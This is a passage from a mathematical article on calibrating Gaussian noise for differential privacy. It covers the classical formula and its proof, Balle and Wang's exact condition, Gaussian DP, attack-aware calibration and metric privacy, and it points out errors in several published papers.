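loss = ((z + D)² − z²) / (2σ²) = D²/(2σ²) + D·z/σ².

The noise z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the loss is a constant times z plus another constant, so the loss is also Gaussian. Its mean is η = D²/(2σ²) and its standard deviation is D/σ, so its variance is D²/σ² = 2η. Balle and Wang (2018) start their analysis from this fact in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*.

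For the average over 1,000 records, two neighbours at the full distance D = 0.004 give a loss with mean 0.0053 and standard deviation 1/9.69 ≈ 0.103. A loss of ε = 0.5 is 4.79 standard deviations above the mean, so it is very rare.

The distribution depends on x and x′ only through D, so swapping them does not change it. Any bound on the loss in one direction therefore also holds in the other.

### Bounding the tail

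Because Brown and Liu split the outputs into good and bad ones, it is enough to show that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Let G be a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Subtracting the mean of the loss from ε and dividing by its standard deviation gives

Pr[loss > ε] = Pr[G > εσ/D − D/(2σ)].

The threshold on the right falls as D grows, so the worst neighbours are those with the largest D. If D never exceeds Δ, replacing D with Δ covers every pair. This step requires Δ to bound D for all neighbours, because any pair with D greater than Δ has a lower threshold than the one calculated from Δ.

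Write σ = cΔ/ε. The threshold becomes

t = c − ε/(2c).

For t > 0, a standard bound on the Gaussian tail is

Pr[G > t] ≤ e^(−t²/2) / (t·√(2π)).

To prove it, we multiply the density by z/t inside the integral from t to infinity. This factor is at least 1 there, so the integral can only grow, and the new integral evaluates exactly to the right-hand side.

Squaring the threshold gives t² = c² − ε + ε²/(4c²), which is at least c² − ε. Hence e^(−t²/2) is at most e^(ε/2)·e^(−c²/2). The formula sets c² = 2 ln(1.25/δ), so e^(−c²/2) = δ/1.25, and altogether

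Pr[loss > ε] ≤ δ · e^(ε/2) / (1.25·√(2π)·t) ≈ δ · e^(ε/2) / (3.13·t).

We still need to check that e^(ε/2) ≤ 3.13·t, and this step uses the assumption that ε < 1. Under that assumption, e^(ε/2) is below 1.65. For δ ≤ ½, which includes every value of practical interest, c is at least 1.35, so t is at least 0.98 and 3.13·t is at least 3.07. The loss therefore exceeds ε with probability at most δ. A σ larger than the formula requires only raises the threshold, so the conclusion still holds.

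As ε grows, e^(ε/2) grows exponentially while t shrinks, so the last inequality eventually fails. Zhao and colleagues show that the formula itself, not just the proof, fails for large enough ε because it gives too little noise.

In the running example, the loss exceeds 0.5 with probability 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, about a twelfth of the permitted 10⁻⁵, so the formula adds more noise than necessary. Using the exact condition removes the excess.

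### Where 1.25 comes from

The proof above never needed a constant as large as 1.25. The original proof did, because it bounds the noise in both directions, although only noise in one direction raises the loss. That doubles the tail bound to √(2/π)·e^(−t²/2)/t. It then drops the factor 1/t, which is safe once t is at least 1, and replaces t² by c² − 8/9. The requirement becomes

√(2/π) · e^(4/9) · e^(−c²/2) ≤ δ, or c² ≥ 2 ln(1.244/δ),

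and 1.25 is 1.244 rounded up.

The 8/9 is the value of ε − ε²/(4c²), the gap between c² and t², at c = 3/2 and ε = 1. For larger c the gap rises towards 1, and the same calculation would give a constant of 1.32 instead. The theorem still holds because the proof dropped a factor of 1/t, which more than compensates for the larger gap.

The tail bound is also a problem in Wu's proof. Wu replaces 1.25 with 2 and uses the simpler bound 2e^(−t²/2), without the factor 1/t. Because t² is smaller than c² by almost ε, this bound is nearly δ·e^(ε/2) and slightly exceeds δ, so the proof has a gap, although the theorem is correct. Brown and Liu also use 2 but keep the 1/t, and their proof works. It requires e^(ε/2) ≤ √(2π)·t, which holds for ε ≤ 1 and δ ≤ ½ because the left side is at most 1.65 and the right side is at least 3.42.

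*Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) calls the tail bound in Dwork and Roth's proof problematic and takes a different route. With s = √(2 ln(2/δ)), the simple bound 2e^(−s²/2) is exactly δ, so it is enough to choose σ such that the threshold t equals s. For Δ = 1 this is a quadratic equation in σ, whose positive solution is

σ = (s + √(s² + 2ε)) / (2ε).

No step requires ε to be small, so the result holds for every ε. It uses slightly more noise in the running example, where the multiplier is 9.98 instead of 9.69.

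### How σ responds to ε, δ and L

The average used a map g with Lipschitz constant L = 2, and Δ = 2L/1,000. Changing one quantity at a time gives:

| Change | Δ | Noise multiplier | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵, L = 2) | 0.004 | 9.69 | 0.0388 |
| Halve ε to 0.25 | 0.004 | 19.38 | 0.0775 |
| Divide δ by 1,000, to 10⁻⁸ | 0.004 | 12.21 | 0.0489 |
| Double L to 4 | 0.008 | 9.69 | 0.0775 |

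Halving ε or doubling L doubles the noise, while making δ one thousand times smaller increases it by only 26%. The effect of doubling L on accuracy depends on why L doubled. If the curator replaces g by 2g, the average doubles along with the noise, so the relative accuracy stays the same. If g stays the same and the curator has only proved a weaker bound, the noise doubles relative to the average.

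The number of coordinates, k, does not appear in the formula, but it affects the total error because the noise vector has a typical norm of σ√k. For g(x) = 2x, the true average has norm at most 2, and at σ = 0.0388 the typical norm of the noise exceeds that once k is above about 2,700. A curator releasing many coordinates needs more records, a larger ε or a way to reduce the number of coordinates first.

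Researchers still calibrate noise with the classical formula. Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026), in *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, use it to produce the parameters of a neural network from private data without the usual noisy training. A network trained on public data turns each private record into a vector. They scale these vectors down to norm at most C, average all N of them and add Gaussian noise once, and a second public network converts the noisy average into parameters. Putting the sensitivity bound 2C/N into the formula gives their condition

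σ² ≥ 8C² · ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²N²).

They state the formula for ε below 1, but their sample images are for ε = 2. According to Zhao and colleagues, the formula still gives enough noise at ε = 2 when δ = 10⁻⁵.

### What happens when a premise fails

The distribution of the loss can be used to calculate the effect of a wrong sensitivity bound. If the curator of the 1,000 records uses the radius of the unit ball instead of its diameter, the noise is halved and the loss for the worst-case neighbours has standard deviation 0.206. The loss then exceeds 0.5 about 1% of the time, which is 1,000 times δ.

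Using the wrong norm can be worse. Suppose the output has 100 coordinates, one person can change each of them by 0.004, and the curator takes 0.004 as the sensitivity. The Euclidean distance between the outputs can be √100 times as large, or 0.04. With σ = 0.0388, the mean loss is 0.53, so the loss exceeds ε more than half the time. A curator who instead uses the sum of the absolute changes only adds more noise than necessary, because that sum is never smaller than the Euclidean norm.

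Independence between coordinates matters even when the noise in each has the right σ. If a program draws one random number and adds it to both coordinates of a two-dimensional output, anyone can subtract one coordinate from the other and obtain the exact difference between the true values, however large σ is. The guarantee still holds when the coordinates have independent noise of different strengths, provided the smallest σ satisfies the formula, because the additional noise in the other coordinates counts as post-processing.

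### Choosing δ

In the worst case, an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism publishes the records of nδ out of n people on average, so a curator can choose δ by deciding how small nδ should be. Keeping nδ at 0.01 requires δ = 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 people and δ = 10⁻⁸ for a million.

Larger datasets need less noise for the average, even with a smaller δ. The smaller δ raises the noise multiplier from 9.69 to 12.21, but going from 1,000 to a million records reduces the sensitivity of the average by a factor of 1,000, so the standard deviation drops from 0.0388 to about 0.00005.

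Wu recommends a δ of about 2⁻²⁰, roughly one in a million, or ideally about 2⁻¹²⁸. The second value is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, far below anything that matters in practice, yet the multiplier for ε = 0.5 rises only to 26.7, less than three times its value at δ = 10⁻⁵. So there is little reason to avoid a very small δ when the noise is Gaussian.

### Why δ is not quite a failure probability

It is tempting to read ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ as a promise that the loss stays below 0.5 except once in 100,000 releases, when privacy fails. For Gaussian noise, this gets both the frequency and the severity wrong. These are the probabilities for the running example, with σ = 0.0388 and neighbours at the full distance of 0.004:

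| Privacy loss above | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.6 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻²² |

The loss exceeds 0.5 about once in 1.2 million releases. When it does, it is usually only just above 0.5, and in 199 cases out of 200 it is below 0.6, so exceeding ε is not comparable to publishing a record. δ can also be too low an estimate of how often the loss exceeds ε, as it is when the curator reduces σ until the definition only just holds.

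Each row of the table is also a valid (ε, δ) pair for the same mechanism, because the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The curator could equally describe the release as (0.25, 0.009)- or (1, 3 × 10⁻²²)-differentially private. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* criticizes many articles for looking at a single point on this curve of (ε, δ) pairs, which it compares to studying an elephant from one hair on its tail.

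Someone who knows only the published ε and δ, and not the type of noise, can't draw up such a table. Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker statement that holds for every mechanism. For any ε* above ε, the loss lies between −ε* and ε* except with probability at most

δ · (1 + e^(−ε*)) / (1 − e^(ε − ε*)).

With ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε* = 1, this is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. A published guarantee of (0.5, 10⁻⁵) means the loss is at most 1 in either direction, except in at most 3.5 out of 100,000 releases. In those releases the loss could be infinite, though not if the noise is Gaussian.

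## The exact condition on the noise

The classical formula adds more noise than necessary when ε is small, and Balle and Wang worked out exactly how much is enough. If f has L2 sensitivity Δ, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

The condition holds for every ε ≥ 0, not just for ε below 1. Because it is both necessary and sufficient, the smallest σ that satisfies it is the smallest that gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy with Gaussian noise. For the average over 1,000 records, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, using this condition instead of the classical formula lowers the noise multiplier from 9.69 to 7.03 and σ from 0.0388 to 0.0281. With the classical formula, the curator would need about 1,380 records to get noise that low.

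### The worst set of outputs

Let x and x′ be neighbouring inputs, and let p and p′ be the densities of M(x) and M(x′). For any set S of outputs, Pr[M(x) ∈ S] − e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] is the integral of p − e^ε·p′ over S. The integrand is positive exactly where the privacy loss exceeds ε, so the integral is largest when S is the set S* of all such outputs. Differential privacy requires the integral to be at most δ for every S, and if this holds for S*, it holds for every other S.

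For Gaussian noise, S* is easy to describe. As in the classical proof, only the direction from f(x′) to f(x) matters, and f(x) lies a distance D further along it. The loss is D²/(2σ²) + D·z/σ², which exceeds ε when the noise z is greater than εσ²/D − D/2. So S* consists of the outputs that lie more than εσ²/D − D/2 beyond f(x). Measured from f(x′), the same outputs lie more than εσ²/D + D/2 away. Dividing both distances by σ gives

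Pr[M(x) ∈ S*] = Φ(D/(2σ) − εσ/D),

Pr[M(x′) ∈ S*] = Φ(−D/(2σ) − εσ/D).

Substituting these into the inequality gives the exact condition for one pair of neighbours, with D in place of Δ.

The classical proof loses accuracy in two places. It replaces the probability that the loss exceeds ε with an upper bound on the Gaussian tail, and it drops the term with e^ε. Dropping the term matters more. With the classical noise in the running example, the exact condition gives δ = 8.207 × 10⁻⁷ − 8.046 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, about 600 times smaller than the 10⁻⁵ the curator wanted. Computing the tail exactly while still ignoring the e^ε term would lower the noise multiplier from 9.69 to 8.65, and including the term lowers it further to 7.03.

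Balle and Wang also show that better tail bounds can't fix the classical approach when ε is close to 0. The mean of the privacy loss is positive, so for neighbours with different outputs the loss exceeds 0 more than half the time, however large σ is. A proof that only bounds the probability that the loss exceeds ε therefore cannot establish (0, δ)-differential privacy for δ below ½, although Gaussian noise can achieve it.

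### Overestimates of the sensitivity are safe

The condition must hold for every pair of neighbours, whose outputs may be any distance D ≤ Δ apart. A short calculation shows that the left-hand side increases with D, so checking D = Δ is enough.

Let μ = D/σ and t = ε/μ − μ/2, so that the left-hand side becomes

h(μ) = Φ(−t) − e^ε · Φ(−t − μ).

Write φ for the density of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since (t + μ)² − t² = 2ε, we have e^ε·φ(t + μ) = φ(t). Differentiating h and using this identity gives

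h′(μ) = φ(t)·(½ + ε/μ²) + φ(t)·(½ − ε/μ²) = φ(t),

which is always positive. Balle and Wang prove the same lemma with the mean of the privacy loss as the variable.

This lemma makes Lipschitz bounds usable here. Any σ that satisfies the condition with L·r in place of Δ also satisfies it with the true Δ, although a smaller σ might be enough.

The effect of an error in the sensitivity bound depends heavily on whether the bound is too high or too low. Suppose a curator uses σ = 0.0281, calibrated to a sensitivity of 0.004 for (0.5, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy. If the true sensitivity is only 0.002, δ at ε = 0.5 is about 10⁻¹⁴, and a curator who later proves the smaller bound can also restate the guarantee as (0.235, 10⁻⁵) without changing the release. If the true sensitivity is 0.008, δ at ε = 0.5 is about 0.006, nearly 600 times the promised value.

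### Finding σ by bisection

No elementary formula solves the condition for σ, but the left-hand side falls steadily as σ grows, so a computer can find the solution by bisection. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a search could go as follows:

| Noise multiplier tried | Left-hand side | Multiplier must lie |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | above 4 |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | between 4 and 8 |
| 6 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | between 6 and 8 |
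| 7 | 1.07 × 10⁻⁵ | between 7 and 8 |

Twenty more halvings narrow the interval to about a millionth of its width. The program should then return the upper end, because the lower end does not satisfy the condition.

Balle and Wang compute Φ from the error function erf, which most numerical software provides, as Φ(t) = (1 + erf(t/√2))/2. They warn of numerical instability near σ = Δ/√(2ε), where the argument of the first Φ changes sign, and their program searches the two sides of that point separately.

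A very small δ causes a different problem. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, the formula with erf returns exactly 0 once t is below about −8.4, so the left-hand side appears to be 0 and any δ seems to be satisfied. With Wu's cautious δ of 2⁻¹²⁸ and ε = 0.5, a naive search could accept a noise multiplier of 17. The correct value is 25.3, and at 17 the true δ is around 10⁻¹⁹ instead of 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The identity from the monotonicity proof avoids this, because it turns the left-hand side into

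φ(t) · [R(t) − R(t + μ)], where R(s) = Φ(−s)/φ(s).

Numerical libraries can compute R directly using the scaled complementary error function. The expression no longer contains the factor e^ε, which overflows for very large ε.

Someone without such software can use a formula. Zhao and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 and every δ below ½ it is enough to take

σ = Δ · (c + √(c² + ε)) / (ε√2), with c = √(ln(2/(√(16δ + 1) − 1))).

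In the running example this gives a multiplier of 9.11, a little better than the classical 9.69 but well above 7.03. Its main advantage is that it remains valid for large ε.

### Where the classical formula stops working

The following table compares the two calibrations for δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column shows the δ that noise from the classical formula actually achieves.

| ε | Classical σ/Δ | Exact σ/Δ | δ achieved by the classical noise |
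|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.45 | 30.75 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 9.69 | 7.03 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.42 | 1.99 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 0.242 | 0.290 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

For δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical formula adds more noise than necessary up to ε = 8, so it still meets the privacy guarantee there, even though its proof covers only ε up to 1. By ε = 9 it adds too little noise, and at ε = 20 the actual δ is about 150 times the target. Zhao and colleagues put the crossover at ε = 8.43 for this δ. A larger δ lowers the crossover, to ε = 7.47 for δ = 10⁻³.

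Zhao and colleagues list twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that used the classical formula or its 2006 version at values of ε too large for the formula to hold, mostly ε = 10. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.01, for example, the classical formula gives σ = 0.311Δ, while the exact condition requires 0.350Δ. The guarantee as originally stated is therefore false, but the shortfall is modest, and a curator can repair it by adding slightly more noise or reporting a slightly larger δ.

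For small ε, the exact condition mainly improves accuracy. In the running example, the typical norm of the noise now exceeds 2, the largest possible norm of the average, above about 5,100 coordinates instead of 2,700. The curator can't reduce Gaussian noise further without weakening the privacy guarantee, but processing the noisy output doesn't weaken it. Balle and Wang recommend, among other methods, the James–Stein estimator, which multiplies a noisy vector y with k ≥ 3 coordinates by 1 − (k − 2)σ²/‖y‖². With 5,100 coordinates and an average of norm 2, this roughly halves both the output and the expected squared error.

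### A variant without the factor of 2

Small changes to the formula can invalidate it even for ε ≤ 1. d'Orsi and Novikov (2025), in *Tight Differentially Private PCA via Matrix Coherence*, a paper on finding the main directions of variation in a private matrix, state that Gaussian noise with variance

σ² = Δ² · log(2/δ) / ε²

is enough for all ε and δ up to 1. The 2006 formula has the same form but with 2·ln(2/δ). If "log" means the natural logarithm, the variant gives a multiplier of 3.49 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, where the exact condition requires 3.73. The noise then achieves a δ of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost three times the promised value.

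If "log" means the base-2 logarithm, the multiplier rises to 4.20, which is enough in this case but not in general. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 2⁻¹²⁸, the base-2 version gives 22.7, but the required multiplier is 25.3. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any fixed ε, the smallest sufficient σ approaches Δ·√(2 ln(1/δ))/ε as δ goes to 0, so any formula with a constant below 2 in front of the natural logarithm gives too little noise once δ is small enough.

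The error has little effect on the main results of d'Orsi and Novikov because their accuracy bounds leave constant factors unspecified, but it would matter to someone who copied the variance into a program.

### Very small and very large ε

As ε goes to 0, the classical σ grows without limit, but the exact σ does not. At ε = 0 the condition becomes

Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − Φ(−Δ/(2σ)) ≤ δ,

and Balle and Wang show that σ = Δ/(2δ) always satisfies it. For small δ the smallest sufficient value is about 0.4·Δ/δ. Zhao and colleagues point out that the noise for ε = 0 is also enough for every larger ε, so it puts a ceiling on the exact σ.

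With δ = 10⁻⁵ this ceiling is of little practical use, because it would require σ ≈ 160 in the running example, where the average has norm at most 2. Vadhan's argument that a tiny δ on its own rules out useful answers also applies here.

Large values of ε are more common in practice, and there the noise cannot fall as fast as 1/ε. Consider σ = Δ/√(2ε). The argument of the first Φ is then 0, so the left-hand side equals

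½ − e^ε · Φ(−√(2ε)).

This δ is 0.29 at ε = 1 and rises towards ½ as ε grows. Any smaller δ requires σ > Δ/√(2ε). The classical σ shrinks like 1/ε, so it eventually falls below this limit. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any fixed δ, the ratio of the exact σ to Δ/√(2ε) approaches 1 as ε grows, so quadrupling a very large ε only halves the noise.

The theorem published by Balle and Wang contains an error here. It gives the lower bound σ ≥ Δ/√(2ε) for every δ below ½ − e^(−3ε)/√(4πε), which is 0.486 at ε = 1. But σ = Δ/√2 achieves δ = 0.29 at that ε, so a δ of 0.4 needs less noise than this bound requires. The factor e^(−3ε) should be 1, which lowers the limit on δ at ε = 1 to 0.218. Sensible values of δ are far smaller, so the conclusion about large ε still holds.

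### Everything depends on μ = Δ/σ

The exact condition contains Δ and σ only through their ratio μ = Δ/σ, the inverse of the noise multiplier. For a given μ, the smallest δ at each ε is

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

So μ alone determines the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. The number of coordinates, the units of the output and the function f affect the curve only through μ. In the running example with exact calibration, μ = 1/7.03 ≈ 0.142.

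Dong, Roth and Su also introduced a definition of privacy based directly on μ. Suppose an attacker knows that the input was either x or x′ and has to guess which from the output. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if for all neighbours x and x′ this is at least as hard as guessing whether a single number came from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1.

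To make it concrete, let the false positive rate q be the probability that the attacker says "x" when the input was x′, and let the true positive rate be the probability of saying "x" when it was x. The best strategy for telling the two Gaussians apart is to say "x" whenever the number exceeds a threshold. A false positive rate of q requires the threshold −Φ⁻¹(q), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and the true positive rate is then

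Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + μ).

Adding Gaussian noise to a function satisfies this definition with μ = Δ/σ, because rotating the axes and dividing the output by σ turns the attacker's problem into this one, with means at most μ apart. For μ = 0.142 and a false positive rate of 5%, the attacker detects the true input at most 6.7% of the time. The (0.5, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy guarantee alone gives a weaker bound of e^0.5 · 5% + 0.001% ≈ 8.2%.

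The ratio μ also determines the Rényi divergence, the quantity behind the Rényi differential privacy that Near and Darais prefer. For an order α > 1, the divergence between the output distributions under x and x′ is

D_α = ln E[e^((α − 1)·loss)] / (α − 1),

where E is the average over outputs under x. For neighbours at the full distance Δ, the loss is Gaussian with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². The average of e^(s·loss) for such a variable is e^(s·μ²/2 + s²·μ²/2). Setting s = α − 1 gives an exponent of (α − 1)·α·μ²/2, and therefore

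D_α = αμ²/2.

In the running example, the divergence of order 2 is about 0.02. The divergence is finite for every order, but it would be infinite if the mechanism published a record outright with any positive probability. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) criticises describing Gaussian noise by one or a few (ε, δ) pairs because doing so hides this difference.

### The case for reporting μ

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue that researchers should report μ instead of one (ε, δ) pair. Their main example is an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks privately, which adds Gaussian noise to the gradients at every step. At a false positive rate of 10%, an attacker trying to tell whether a particular image was in the training data has a true positive rate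 of at most 61%. The (ε, δ) guarantee for δ = 10⁻⁵ alone would limit this rate only to 99.95%, which is close to no guarantee.

The 61% corresponds to μ = 1.57. A summary table in the same paper lists this classifier under μ = 1.3, which would imply a limit of about 51%, so the table seems to overstate the model's privacy.

Reporting μ also makes guarantees comparable. According to Gomez and colleagues, Gaussian noise calibrated to (6, 10⁻⁵) has μ = 1.31 and noise calibrated to (8, 10⁻⁹) has μ = 1.26, so the second release is more private despite its larger ε. People usually choose δ according to the size of the dataset, so published values of ε often come with different values of δ and cannot be compared directly.

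For a single release with Gaussian noise, μ describes the guarantee completely. After many noisy steps on random parts of the data, as in DP-SGD, μ gives only an upper bound on what an attacker can do. Gomez and colleagues find that this bound is nearly exact for typical settings. They obtain μ = 2.702 for the main algorithm of the 2020 US census, which allows an attacker with a false positive rate of 10% a true positive rate of up to 92%.

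The parameter μ can replace ε and δ only when the type of noise is known. Gomez and colleagues prove that for any ε and any δ > 0, some (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanisms, such as those that occasionally publish a record, do not satisfy μ-GDP for any finite μ.

A regulator used to ε still has to decide which μ is acceptable. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, suggest μ = ε/5 as a cautious conversion from pure differential privacy, and μ = ε/3 where very unlikely events can be ignored. They base the comparison on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 1, this ratio is at most e ≈ 2.72. Gaussian noise stays within that limit with μ = 0.23 at a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, and with μ = 0.4 at a rate of 1%.

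For any fixed μ > 0, the ratio grows without bound as the false positive rate goes to 0, so the conversion depends on how rare the events of interest are. For ε = 0.5, the cautious rule gives μ = 0.1, so the noise multiplier is 10, which happens to be close to the classical 9.69.

### Calibrating to an attack

If what matters is the success of an attacker, the curator can skip ε and δ and choose σ to limit that success directly. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, develop methods for this. For a single release with Gaussian noise, the answer is a formula. To keep the true positive rate at or below p when the false positive rate is q, with p at least q, solve Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + μ) = p for μ = Δ/σ:

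σ = Δ / (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), for p > q.

Suppose the curator of the 1,000 records wants to limit an attacker with a 5% false positive rate to a true positive rate of at most 10%. The formula gives a noise multiplier of 1/(1.645 − 1.282) ≈ 2.75. If the curator instead uses ε and δ to set the limit, they need e^ε · 0.05 + δ ≤ 0.1, which for δ = 10⁻⁵ means ε ≈ 0.69. The exact condition then requires a multiplier of 5.21, nearly twice as much noise for the same limit.

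Reducing the noise weakens protection at other false positive rates. With the multiplier of 2.75, the release satisfies only (1.4, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker's true positive rate can reach 0.32%, compared with 0.19% for the noisier release. A curator who worries more about a few confident identifications than about many uncertain ones should set the limit at a low false positive rate.

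Kulynych and colleagues report similar savings for DP-SGD, where their method cuts the noise by up to half. When they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, accuracy rose by up to 18.3 percentage points at the same stated level of risk. These gains are relative to deriving the risk from a single (ε, δ) pair, as in the calculation with ε ≈ 0.69. They come from measuring the risk of a given amount of noise more accurately, so the method does not help a curator who needs a particular ε and δ for other reasons.

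They advise against calibrating only to the attacker's advantage, the largest possible difference between the true and false positive rates. For Gaussian noise the advantage is

2Φ(μ/2) − 1,

which is the left-hand side of the exact condition at ε = 0. Limiting the advantage to η is therefore the same as requiring (0, η)-differential privacy, which allows a mechanism to publish everyone's record with probability η. Kulynych and colleagues calculate that for some mechanisms, calibrating to an advantage of 0.5 instead of deriving that limit from ε and a small δ can raise the true positive rate by 30 percentage points at a false positive rate of 10%. The increase is smaller for Gaussian noise. For mechanisms that can fail catastrophically, they recommend going back to ε and a δ far below 1/n.

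## Privacy that scales with the distance between inputs

Ordinary differential privacy applies the same ε to every pair of neighbouring inputs. This requires a lot of noise when the input is a single image and any two images are neighbours. Two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can be up to about 55 apart in Euclidean distance, so releasing one of them at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 207, about 200 times the full range of a pixel value. Metric privacy avoids this by allowing weaker protection for inputs that are further apart.

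### Indistinguishability per unit of distance

In 2013 Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, developed the idea for arbitrary distances. A mechanism M satisfies metric privacy with level ε and distance d if, for all inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Their definition has no δ. They give the example of a man who doesn't mind revealing that he is in Paris rather than New York, but wants to hide whether he is at the Moulin Rouge or in his office at Place d'Italie. Those two places are about 6 km apart, so with ε = 0.1 per kilometre, no output is more than e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times as likely from one as from the other. Paris and New York are about 5,800 km apart, so the bound between them is e^580, which is too large to give any protection.

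The value of ε now depends on the unit of distance, so the same guarantee has ε = 0.0001 when distance is measured in metres. *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020) treats ε as the privacy level for one unit of distance and ε·r as the level within a radius r. *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice* (2014) warns that this ε cannot be compared with the ε of ordinary differential privacy.

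Pure differential privacy is the special case in which the distance d is the number of records that differ. If changing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, changing k records changes it by at most a factor of e^(kε), because the factors multiply. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues state that the guarantee for neighbouring datasets is equivalent to this guarantee at every distance. With δ > 0, changing k records one at a time also multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε), which is about 12,800 for ε = 1 and ten steps. A definition that keeps δ constant at every distance therefore requires more than the guarantee for neighbours provides.

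Metric privacy limits how well an attacker can tell nearby inputs apart. If the attacker already knows that the secret lies in a set whose members are at most r apart, seeing the output changes the attacker's probability for any member by a factor of at most e^(εr). Chatzikokolakis and colleagues suggest using this when someone is willing to reveal an approximate value but not the exact one, such as her age group but not her date of birth.

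The choice of distance determines which differences the guarantee hides. Laud, Pankova and Pettai (2020), in *A Framework of Metrics for Differential Privacy from Local Sensitivity*, point out that privacy is weaker when a distance is larger than the data owner intended. This can easily happen with Euclidean distance between images. Brightening every value of a 32-by-32 color image by 0.1 moves it by 5.5, while turning a patch of 3 by 3 pixels from black to white moves it by only 5.2. Replacing one face with another might change 1,000 values by 0.3 each, a distance of 9.5, and even ε = 1 would allow output probabilities to differ by a factor of about 13,000.

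### A sensitivity that is a ratio

Some work on images and embeddings (the vectors in which a neural network encodes its inputs) combines metric privacy with a "Lipschitz sensitivity", the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / d(x, x′)

over all pairs of different inputs. This is just the Lipschitz constant L, so using it in place of the ordinary sensitivity Δ is safe only if neighbours are at most 1 apart.

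The ratio is useful because it can be finite even when Δ is infinite. One example is the identity function on an unbounded space where any two inputs are neighbours. Embeddings often have no natural limit on their length, and imposing one may distort them.

*FedXDS* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2025) gives this as one reason for using the ratio. The method is for federated learning, in which several clients train a model together while keeping their raw data to themselves. Training works poorly when the clients' data differ greatly, and sharing some of the data helps. In FedXDS, each client therefore keeps the pixels of an image that matter most for classification, sets the others to zero, adds Gaussian noise and shares the result once, together with the image's exact label.

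Calibrating noise to the ratio makes σ independent of the number of dimensions, as they also claim, but the privacy guarantee still depends on that number. Metric privacy multiplies ε by the distance between two images, and the largest possible distance grows with the square root of the number of pixel values.

### The argument that the distance cancels

Hoefler and colleagues use the classical formula with L in place of Δ,

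σ = L·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

and claim that it gives metric privacy with an added δ for all pairs of inputs. Mukherjee and Lokam (2023), in *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning*, state nearly the same result and sketch a proof. Written out in full, the argument is as follows:

1. Two inputs at distance ρ have outputs at most Lρ apart.
2. At that distance, the definition is the ordinary inequality with ερ in place of ε.
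3. By the classical formula, the inequality holds if σ ≥ Lρ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (ερ).
4. The distance ρ cancels, so the same σ works for every pair.

Step 3 mistakenly applies the classical formula at privacy level ερ. Dwork and Roth prove that formula only for levels below 1, but an unbounded space contains pairs of inputs with ερ far above 1, however small ε is.

Mukherjee and Lokam state the restriction ε < 1 with the ordinary formula but omit it from their Proposition 31 for metric privacy. The proposition also has ln(1.25/δ) in place of 2 ln(1.25/δ). This is probably a misprint, since their ordinary formula has the 2, but it makes the proposition false even at short distances. For δ = 10⁻⁵ and ερ = 1, the printed condition allows an actual δ of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Their main results on reconstructing training data do not depend on the proposition. Hoefler and colleagues include the factor of 2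 but also omit the restriction.

### How δ grows with distance

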